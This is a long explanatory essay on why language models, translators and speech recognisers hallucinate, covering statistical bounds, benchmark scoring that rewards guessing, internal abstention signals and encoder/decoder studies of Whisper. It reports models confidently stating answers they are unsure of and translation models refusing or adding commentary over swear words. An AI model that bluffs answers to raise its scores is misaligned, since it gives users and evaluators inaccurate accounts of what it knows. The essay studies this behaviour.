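The argument uses an old statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The estimated chance that the next such statement concerns someone whose birthday hasn't appeared yet is 200/1,000, or 20%. If many birthdays have appeared just once, many others probably haven't appeared at all.

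A model that predicts text well should therefore give about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to birthdays that weren't in its training text. But if it generates text with those same probabilities, it has to guess dates it can't know. About 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements it generates would contain a guessed date, and random guessing would get only about one in 365 of those right, leaving about 199 false. The birthdays that appeared once in training needn't be among these errors, since the model may have memorised them. Their number only indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training text.

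The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of facts in the training data, counting repeats, and M is the share of them that appear exactly once. F is the number of true statements of this kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. A model is calibrated if the statements it assigns a given probability occur that often on average. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no falsehoods and at most one such fact per document, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

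For lunches, there are vastly more false statements than true ones, so the term with F/H almost vanishes. For birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one. The term is then 300/364, or 0.82, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays and also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know":

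error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once with an actual answer, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 0.2, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound can't be much higher.

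### Telling true statements from false ones

The birthday result follows from a more general link between writing statements and judging them. The link involves a test in which half the statements are true and come from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from a set E of plausible falsehoods. We can apply a language model to this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods in E.

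Suppose the model accepts 30% of the falsehoods. There are 0.3 · |E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate one of them more than 30% of the time. Yet these mistakes affect only 15% of the test, because falsehoods make up half of it. The error rate in writing is therefore roughly at least twice the error rate in judging:

err ≥ 2 · err_judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last two terms allow for true statements that the model wrongly rejects.

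Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart will therefore cause errors in generated text, even if the training text contains none. True and false birthdays are hard to tell apart because birthdays follow no pattern. In other cases, the model is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

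The argument also depends on calibration, which ordinary training encourages. If δ were far from zero, training could lower the cross-entropy loss by multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by one constant and rescaling the rest, so it should remove the mismatch. A model that always declined to answer would avoid errors but predict its training text badly. Kalai and Vempala note that writers seldom begin to state a fact and then retract it because they have no idea.

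### What a guess earns

Models are calibrated right after pretraining. Developers then train them further on conversations and rewards, which could teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

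"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. A correct answer earns one point, and abstaining always scores zero. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives this expected score for four levels of confidence.

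| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than an abstention. Guessing can also change how models rank. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. The model that guesses scores 64 on average and ranks above the one that abstains, which scores 60. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's 36 wrong answers reduce its average score to 28.

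Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. They therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much, and want the main tests to change.

This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, not an experiment that changed the scoring and retrained the models. Kang and colleagues' experiment with varied rewards supports the argument, but models do not always respond to incentives so readily. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. When they retrained models with different rewards for abstaining,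 the share of questions the models answered barely changed. Changing the scores may therefore reduce guessing without giving developers precise control over it.

### A plausible date, but which one?

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. His birthday is in autumn. A pressure to answer explains why the model gave a date despite the instruction, and what it had learned about birthdays explains why its answers were real dates in the requested format. The theory doesn't explain why it chose July 3, because it treats all the unknown dates as equally likely. A real model may favour some dates, perhaps because they are common in its training text, but that would be an example of the best constant guess described in the first explanation.

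Guesses about less arbitrary facts can be partly informed. Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation was called "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is wrong but on the right subject. DeepSeek and Llama invented different titles, also about machine learning, and named the wrong university. The models evidently guessed the field from the name in the question.

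One objection to the theory is that it seems to make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theory applies only to calibrated models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, decline all others and never hallucinate. Training after pretraining can also move a model away from calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

Another objection, raised in *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026), is that the original framework has no idea of truth independent of the training text. If that text comes from Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead starts with a set of errors and assumes that the training data contains none of them. This avoids the problem in the mathematics, but someone still has to decide which real statements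 are errors.

The theory also cannot easily explain invented references to books and articles, because most publications are mentioned more than once. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that they see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many. If they are right, better models should be able to stop. This seems to have happened. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that found that the newest models almost never invent references.

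Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a translation model must hallucinate, because a checker could compare each output with its source and discard the bad ones. Their theorem therefore does not cover the Google Translate prophecies, but a weaker version of the fourth explanation does. Translators seldom write "I can't read this" in place of a translation, so a system trained only on sentence pairs gets almost no examples of declining to translate.

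### Signals that the model does not know

Measurements inside models suggest that they often have the information needed to recognise their own ignorance. Without it, better scoring would do little good. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models on questions with no definite answer and on reading questions that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer 97.6% of the time.

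When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was also higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. Exposure bias can't explain this preference, because the model had not yet written any words that could influence it.

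Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that affected the decision. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, and trained the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and decline the others. They also pushed all the gates first towards open and then towards closed. The parts whose gates resisted mattered to the decision, and made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. Those that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. Strengthening the later parts, even by a factor of a thousand, didn't help much. A small separate classifier that used the activity of the same parts to decide whether to answer was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model itself.

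Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic found in one of its models. A circuit for saying "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal that a name was familiar turned it off. The signal could do this even when the model recognised a name but didn't know the fact in question, and the model then made something up. The questions about Adam Kalai may be examples, since his name appears on many research papers but his birthday rarely appears anywhere. But nobody has traced the signal in the model that gave the three dates.

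In both accounts, the mechanism controls whether the model guesses, while the rest of the network determines the content of the guess. A familiar name could still affect both, because it turns off the default refusal and supplies the associations from which the model builds an answer.

### Chatbot replies in place of translations

A chat model has learned to write things a conventional translator never would, including apologies and refusals. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) studies the results at Language Weaver, a machine translation company. It collects cases of overgeneration, in which a language model adds material that is not in the source, and sorts them by how much of the output is new.

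In the most extreme fluent cases, almost nothing in the output came from the source. Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations in a sample of 4,901 translations from English into Chinese, Japanese or Russian. The sample combined translations with very low scores and translations with perfect scores, so this count doesn't estimate how often overgenerations occur. Most were refusals or comments. One model, given a sentence with a swear word, replied that it didn't "feel comfortable translating that particular phrase". Another, given only "1/3", explained that the fraction needed no translation and then offered a Japanese version in case the user wanted one.

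These outputs are as fluent and recognisable as the biblical ones, but they resemble a conversation with a polite assistant. Hallucinations from older German–English translation look more like hotel reviews. In a set of 380 that Vasileva and Sim also used, the sentence "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears 104 times, for unrelated source sentences. This difference fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that fine-tuning examples can determine what a language model falls back on.

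The new models can decline to translate, but the refusals Vasileva and Sim observed were over vulgar language, threats and copyright, never because the model couldn't interpret the source. That may be because English is so well covered in training. However, the systems that Bansal and colleagues tested on Dinka and Kanuri often fabricated translations when a refusal would have been far more useful. Training a model to refuse one sort of request evidently doesn't make it decline whenever it lacks the information to answer.

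Smaller additions are harder to notice. An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. An Italian translation turned a view of the sea into a "breathtaking" view. Readers might expect such details in a news story or a holiday advertisement. The source sets the subject, and the model adds a detail that usually goes with it. Pressure to answer has little to do with these errors, since the model could have translated the sentences as written.

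Some additions improve a translation, and human translators make them too. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and another translation made it clear that "Al's" was a shop. To find unsupported additions, Vasileva and Sim matched the words of each translation to those of its source and flagged any run of two or more unmatched words. In a test on 197 English–Italian translations, this method caught 17 of 22 overgenerations but also flagged 59 other translations. Three of those 59 contained helpful clarifications, and many of the rest were matching errors or ordinary differences in phrasing. Training a model to be helpful may encourage such clarifications, and simply comparing a translation with its source can't distinguish them from false additions.

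### How often the models of 2026 abstain

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, provides a common measure of guessing. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. The rest are abstentions. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) listed rates from June 2026 of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

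The 86% applies only to the questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly. According to karozieminski, whose newsletter explains the measure, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, which was then a record. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. Knowing more facts doesn't by itself make a model better at declining to answer. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports a similar result for Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

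By November, one model had a far lower rate. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on a new version of the same test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definition is unchanged, at most about 2.3% of the model's responses were wrong answers. Models can therefore know a good deal without guessing at nearly everything else.

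Not all laboratories have moved in that direction. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without outside sources. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score (correct minus incorrect) was slightly lower. The usual right-or-wrong scoring would have counted the same change as progress. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This resembles the gap between internal signals and behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

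OpenAI's figures have also improved, but on a different measure. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reported that the factual error rate on the company's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra. Errors can fall because of more knowledge or more abstention, and the error rate alone doesn't show which.

### Fewer errors or different errors?

Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing abstention training with selective answering, a simpler method in which the model always answers and a separate program withholds the least confident answers. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the program withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, then 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 23%. If training also corrects five of those 16 without making any correct answers wrong, the error rate falls to 16%.

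Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of questions and set a separate program to withhold as many answers as the TruthRL models declined to give. When the program used a good measure of confidence, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The two methods were about equally good at choosing when to abstain. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but mainly because its training had improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues did better still by training a model only for accuracy and adding the program afterwards.

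Selective answering leaves the remaining answers exactly as the model wrote them, but it can change the mix of errors among them. Many measures of confidence involve asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The three different birthdays would fail such a check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that consistent errors can pass it, and that wrong answers need not be random guesses. Models can repeat common human misconceptions or repeatedly invent the same software package name.

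Better abstention may therefore remove mostly arbitrary guesses, so that errors the model makes consistently become a larger share of the remaining errors. If those consistent errors come from frequent statements in the training text, the errors overall would resemble that text more closely, even though there would be fewer of them. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare the wrong answers themselves, not just the error rates, before and after abstention training, and check how often the same claims occur in the training data.

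## Where the input is lost: encoder, attention or decoder

A model could fall back on its prior because its decoder ignores the source, which is how researchers often summarise the first explanation. It could also do so because its encoder turns the source into vectors that carry little information, or the wrong information, even if the decoder uses those vectors as fully as usual. In terms of Bayes' rule, a failed encoder makes the likelihood flat, because nothing in the vectors favours one output over another. When the decoder ignores the source, the vectors do favour the right output, but the decoder gives them too little weight.

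The two accounts predict different measurements. If the decoder ignores good vectors, the source should account for an unusually small share of each prediction, and a separate program should be able to recover the right words from the vectors. If the encoder has failed, that program should fail too, but the source's share could be normal or even high. Cross-attention could also be at fault, in which case the vectors would contain the right information but the decoder would draw on the wrong ones.

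### Dividing a prediction between source and preceding words

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to the Transformer to measure the source's share. The method takes the score of the model's highest-scoring token and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The paper's version ignores negative contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.4 and received +3 from one unit, +1 from another and −2 from a third, it passes 0.3 to the first, 0.1 to the second and nothing to the third.

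The total stays the same throughout. At each cross-attention layer, part of the relevance crosses into the encoder and continues back to the source tokens, while the rest ends up on the output tokens already written. If the total is set to 1, then at every step t

Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(preceding words) = 1

The first token has no preceding words, so its source share is 1. Cross-attention weights can't measure the source share, because they add up to one even when the source doesn't affect the prediction.

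Voita and colleagues applied the method to English–French models, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation went on, with a large drop at the end marker. This happens in good translations too, so a low share late in a sentence is not by itself a sign of failure. As the translation gets longer, there is less doubt about which source words come next, and the decoder has more of its own text to stay consistent with.

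They then replaced the preceding words with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even one random token made the source's share drop sharply, and it stayed low at later positions, as the third explanation predicts. Training that reduced exposure bias also reduced the drop, and a model trained with minimum risk training kept the highest source share after random openings of the models compared. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during ordinary training also raised the share, while doing the same to source words lowered it.

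Voita and colleagues also trained models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs, and those trained on more data generally relied more on the source sentence. This may partly explain why fabricated translations are so common in languages with little data.

However, the researchers supplied the random openings, and a model might rarely write one itself. When the model continued its own translations, the source's share was higher than when it continued human ones. The experiment shows the effect a bad opening can have, but it doesn't show whether real hallucinations have a low source share.

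### Contributions that stay the same at every step

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this on hallucinations that a model had written without a forced opening. They altered 50,000 English sentences by deleting letters, capitalising words or putting a random token at the front. They kept 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable Chinese translation into an unrelated one. One source sentence was about Republicans Abroad not running a similar election. When a few letters were deleted, the model's Chinese translation sounded like the small print of a website, describing administrators' right to keep or delete comments under their jurisdiction.

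The study compared three hypotheses about such cases:

- **Low contribution.** The source contributes too little compared with the preceding words.
- **Local contribution.** A small subset of source tokens supplies most of the source's contribution.
- **Static contribution.** The contributions of the source tokens keep the same proportions from step to step, whatever their total.

The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations, by about 0.1, which is evidence against low contribution. Local contribution was better supported. Fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and they tended to be at the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings were scattered throughout it. The results did not support an older idea that hallucinating models concentrate on the source's end marker. The marker supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in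 hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

Hallucinations differed most clearly from normal translations in static contribution, which is how little the source words' contributions change from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. For example, if three source words contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at one step and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at the next, the similarity is about 0.26. Repetitive hallucinations scored 3.16 standard deviations higher than normal translations, and non-repetitive ones scored 2.16 higher. Attention weights gave the opposite result for non-repetitive hallucinations, so studies that looked only at attention could easily have missed the pattern.

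In a normal translation, the contributions move through the source as the output grows. If they stay the same at every step, the source can still influence what the output is about, but it doesn't show the decoder which part to translate next. The main thing that changes between steps is then the text already written, so a model can draw heavily on its source and still write a sentence that follows from its own earlier words.

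The pattern also appeared in hallucinations from unaltered sources. Xu and colleagues trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 artificial examples, then tested it on translations labelled by bilingual annotators. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random hallucination above a random other translation) was 96.5% for English–Chinese and 91.4% for German–English. Without the static-contribution scores, these figures fell to 80.0% and 76.6%. Between a quarter and a half of the test translations were hallucinations, far more than in ordinary use. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 45% of the detector's top 20 candidates were real hallucinations.

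### Evidence that the source's share can be low

Another set of natural hallucinations gives better support for low source contribution. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used 3,415 labelled German–English translations, of which 323 were hallucinations. It measured the source's share with ALTI+, a different method that treats each layer's output as a sum of contributions from individual tokens. A low share detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUC of 98.7%. At a threshold that caught 90% of them, 67.4% of the flagged translations were real cases, compared with 31.0% when using the model's own confidence.

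The corresponding figures for all hallucinations, including partly detached ones and loops, were only 12.5% and 13.9%. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging the share over the whole output hides fabrications that affect only part of it.

The two studies disagree about total contribution, and neither applied both measures to the same translations. The altered sources may explain some of the difference. A misspelt word or an inserted token could give a translation model a strong but misleading signal, much as random specks misled Kang and colleagues' age estimator, and this would keep the source's share high. An unaltered sentence on an unfamiliar subject may give the model only a weak signal.

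### What the encoder's vectors contain

A measure of contribution shows how much the source affected the output, but not whether the encoder represented it well. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) examined the encoder directly in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*. They tested a model trained on English–German news on 7,883 sentences from TED talks. For 652 of these, the model's translation had almost no overlap with the human one. They then froze the model and trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the words of the human translation from each encoder layer.

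At the last encoder layer, the probe was right 43.4% of the time for the whole test set and 31.5% of the time for the hallucinated sentences. Most of this gap was already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any encoder layer has processed them, where the figures were 39.0% and 28.6%. These results support the view that the decoder receives poor information about the hallucinated sentences.

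When Yan and colleagues removed cross-attention from a decoder layer, the accuracy gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. Removing self-attention, which links the words already written, did not consistently have this effect. They concluded that cross-attention is the part of the decoder most affected by hallucination. But without cross-attention, accuracy at the last layer was only about 5% for both groups, which left little room for a gap.

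The selection of sentences also weakens the result. A sentence counted as hallucinated if the model's translation had little overlap with the human translation, and the probe had to predict the words of that same human translation. A very free human translation would therefore make a sentence look like a hallucination and also make the probe fail. Some of the encoder's apparent weakness may come from the human translations.

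### Removing part of the audio

Speech recognition allows a more direct test, because researchers can delete part of the input and compare recognisers with different decoders. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) silenced 30% of the audio in about 26,000 English recordings and counted insertions, which are transcribed words that match nothing in the correct transcript.

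OpenAI trained the encoder and decoder of Whisper, its speech recogniser, together on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The other models in the table connect an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on text. They differ in how much they compress the audio before it reaches the language model.

| Recogniser | Insertions | Share that were loops |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% |
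| Whisper-large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (low compression) | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (medium compression) | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B (high compression) | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% |

A ninth model in the study, wav2vec2, has no language model. It uses a method called CTC, which assigns letter probabilities to each short frame of audio separately, then merges repeated letters. It doesn't use its earlier output to make later predictions. Fewer than 2% of its insertions were loops, and most were phonetic garble, strings of letters that roughly spell out sounds.

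All the recognisers lost the same audio, but the one that had learned no preferences among word sequences did not replace it with fluent sentences. Its errors looked more like noise. They weren't completely random, because the remaining sounds still influenced the letters, but they had little of the grammar that makes a fabricated transcript believable. Losing the input is therefore not enough to produce fluent errors, and the fluency must come from what a model has learned about text.

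Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data, which differed between the models. Wav2vec2 was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and got 32% of the words wrong even on the intact recordings, while Qwen3-1.7B got under 5% wrong.

The table also counts against the idea that a stronger language model causes more fabrication. Qwen3 has a pretrained language model and made the fewest insertions. Excluding loops, it made about 1,310, compared with about 7,250 for Whisper-small. Granite also has a pretrained language model, but it passes the audio through a narrow bottleneck, and about half of its insertions were loops. This suggests that what reaches the decoder matters as much as the decoder's knowledge of language, but the conclusion rests on a few models that differ in many other ways.

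### Changing Whisper's decoder or its encoder

If hallucination depends on particular parts of the decoder, disabling them should reduce it. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Calm-Whisper* with 8,732 short recordings of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the recordings, and a CTC recogniser did so for 13.52%. Only 8.5% of Whisper's outputs were longer than five tokens.

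Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads. Wang and colleagues disabled one head number at a time across all layers. Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the hallucination rate to 24.10%, and on this basis they state that 3 of 20 heads cause over 75% of the hallucinations. Because the decoder has 32 layers, those 3 head numbers correspond to 96 of its 640 self-attention heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have separate parameters, so there is no obvious reason for them to have the same function.

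The heads' effects aren't additive either. Disabling heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than disabling head 1 alone, and disabling head 0 along with the best three raised the hallucination rate to 28.91%. The three heads also help with real speech, since disabling them raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. Fine-tuning only those heads on noise paired with empty transcripts worked better than disabling them, with a hallucination rate of 15.51% and a word error rate of 2.19%. Fine-tuning the whole decoder this way left a model that almost never produced text for noise but got every word of real speech wrong.

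A change to the encoder works nearly as well. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a separate network to re-express the encoder's activity as thousands of features, of which only 50 are active at a time. They then adjusted the ten features that best predicted hallucination, at two encoder layers, and left the decoder unchanged. On the same city sounds, this cut the hallucination rate from 95.98% to 19.88%, counted slightly differently to account for Whisper's own speech filter. The side effects were larger. The error rate on clean English speech was 3.70%, and errors on Chinese rose steeply, probably because the separate network had not been trained on Chinese speech.

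Aparin and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output already reflects the problem. But some of the information the decoder needs does seem to reach it. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on Whisper's decoder activity at the last token of each transcript. In most layers, it perfectly separated speech from non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as words. This resembles the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that language models contain usable signals of gaps in their knowledge. However, activity at the last token also reflects the words already written. If the fabricated transcripts use a small set of stock phrases, the classifier may have detected the phrases instead of the sound.

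Loops seem to depend on a different part of the decoder. Glazer and colleagues took 102 recordings that made Whisper repeat itself and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a normal recording. Replacing the cross-attention output of layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, while changes to self-attention had no measurable effect. *Calm-Whisper* tested only self-attention heads, and mostly on very short outputs, so the two results concern different failures.

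When a language model serves as the decoder, it can attend to audio and text through the same self-attention, without separate cross-attention. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a recogniser whose self-attention covers the audio, the instructions and the words already written. For correct words, the deeper layers gave more weight to the audio, but for hallucinated words almost all the weight went to text in every layer. After they added separate cross-attention to the audio and a CTC component that supplies timing, insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74% of words. The new design changed both the decoder's access to the audio and the audio representation, so the improvement doesn't show which was at fault.

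### Skipping the last encoder block

The strongest evidence that the input is lost in the encoder comes from other architectures. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a CTC recogniser and a transducer, which has a small "predictor" network that keeps track of the tokens already written. Their encoders have 18 and 17 blocks respectively. The study skipped one block at a time, passing its input straight to the next block, and measured how many transcripts diverged from the correct one, which nearly always meant sharing no four-word sequence with it.

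Skipping any of the middle blocks raised this share by at most 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 points in the transducer, depending on the recording conditions. Among other measurements that pointed to the same stage, a probe's accuracy at identifying letters from the CTC encoder rose from 81% to 99% over the last few blocks. The last encoder blocks in these models seem to turn sound into something the output layers can use.

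However, the damaged models did not hallucinate in the usual sense. A language model classified 354 outputs from these and related experiments and labelled none as fluent fabrications. Without its last block, the CTC model mostly produced garble such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", while the transducer nearly always repeated itself.

Sayed and colleagues therefore describe the loss of usable audio information as a precondition for hallucination, not its complete cause. They also draw no conclusion about how much the predictor's language preferences normally contribute. When they replaced the predictor's output with an average over several recordings, the transducer again mostly repeated itself, but that average still carried information from the recordings. Their results can't rule out that a decoder like Whisper's contributes to hallucination.

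### Rival accounts or successive steps?

Most of these findings come from changing one component and checking whether the error goes away. If an error needs several components, changing any of them can prevent it, so a fix doesn't show where the error began. For example, in another experiment, Glazer and colleagues had Whisper transcribe synthetic sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". In 153 cases, Whisper wrote the expected word. Replacing activity in the encoder with activity from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of these cases, and doing the same in the decoder restored it in 126. Since the two together fixed 136, about 120 of the errors could be fixed in either component.

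The experiment also shows that an encoder can give the decoder wrong information, as well as too little. Disrupting the encoder probably would not have restored the spoken word if the encoder had only been passing on sounds. The encoder had apparently learned which words usually go together, so the division between an encoder that represents the input and a decoder that holds the prior is approximate.

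The findings on *Calm-Whisper*'s heads and the last encoder block are therefore compatible. In a typical case, the encoder produces weak or misleading vectors, cross-attention draws on them in the same way at every step, and the decoder continues from the words it has already produced. The papers still disagree about the size of the source's share. Pure noise may also cause errors differently, because the correct transcript is empty and the decoder only needs to detect that nobody is speaking. If Glazer and colleagues' classifier did pick up the sound itself, the decoder has that information and still produces text, which is closer to the fourth explanation.

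The best evidence for successive steps comes from giving different decoders unfinished encoder output, a milder form of the zeroing that Meng and colleagues used to estimate a recogniser's internal language model. Sayed and colleagues passed the output of earlier encoder blocks straight to a CTC model's output layer and got garbled output at every stage before the last. Glazer and colleagues did the same with Whisper, whose encoder has 32 layers. When given output from about layer 20 to layer 27, Whisper sometimes wrote grammatical text that began like the recording and then departed from it. For example, one speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and then described an upsetting day. Given the output of layer 26, Whisper wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

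The encoders and training data also differ, so the decoders may not account for the whole contrast. But the contrast fits the masking experiment, in which the recogniser without a language model also produced garble. Poor encoder output can explain why a transcript goes wrong, and the decoder's knowledge of text explains why the result is a sentence about going to the bathroom rather than garble.

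Sometimes the model outputs a memorized sentence. In the same test, Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a large language model, wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the sentence comes from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. It is very unlikely to be among the most common sentences in the language model's training text, but it may have been very common in the transcripts paired with Qwen2-Audio's training audio.

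## Overall frequency, or the text that went with similar inputs?

The sentence "Kids are talking by the door" is probably rare in English as a whole but common in the transcripts of one audio collection. Saying that a model writes whatever was "common in its training data" can therefore be misleading. "Common" can refer to overall frequency, p(y), which is what the first explanation predicts in its simplest form. It can also refer to frequency alongside similar inputs, p(y | inputs like this), which the second explanation predicts if the model has learned a faulty pairing. Silence is a good test case for a speech recogniser because the correct transcript is empty, so any text it produces must come from something other than speech in the recording.

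### How a rare line can win

Suppose a training corpus has a million short recordings. The whole transcript is "thank you" for 5,000 of them and a particular subtitler's credit for 100, so "thank you" is 50 times as common overall. Of the million recordings, 200 are silent but have a transcript anyway, which is the credit for 50 of them and "thank you" for 20. Among these silent recordings, the credit has a probability of 0.25 and "thank you" has a probability of 0.10, so the credit is 2.5 times as likely.

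Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Half of the credit's recordings are silent, compared with one in 250 of those for "thank you", so silence is 125 times as likely with the credit, which outweighs the prior of 50 to 1 in favor of "thank you". Silence can therefore be strong evidence about which text usually comes with it, even though it contains no words.

Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment separated overall frequency from frequency among similar inputs. The language model fell back on the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training, not on the average of all answers. Raunak and colleagues' experiment with repeated targets could not separate the two, because adding the bad pairs raised both frequencies.

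### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

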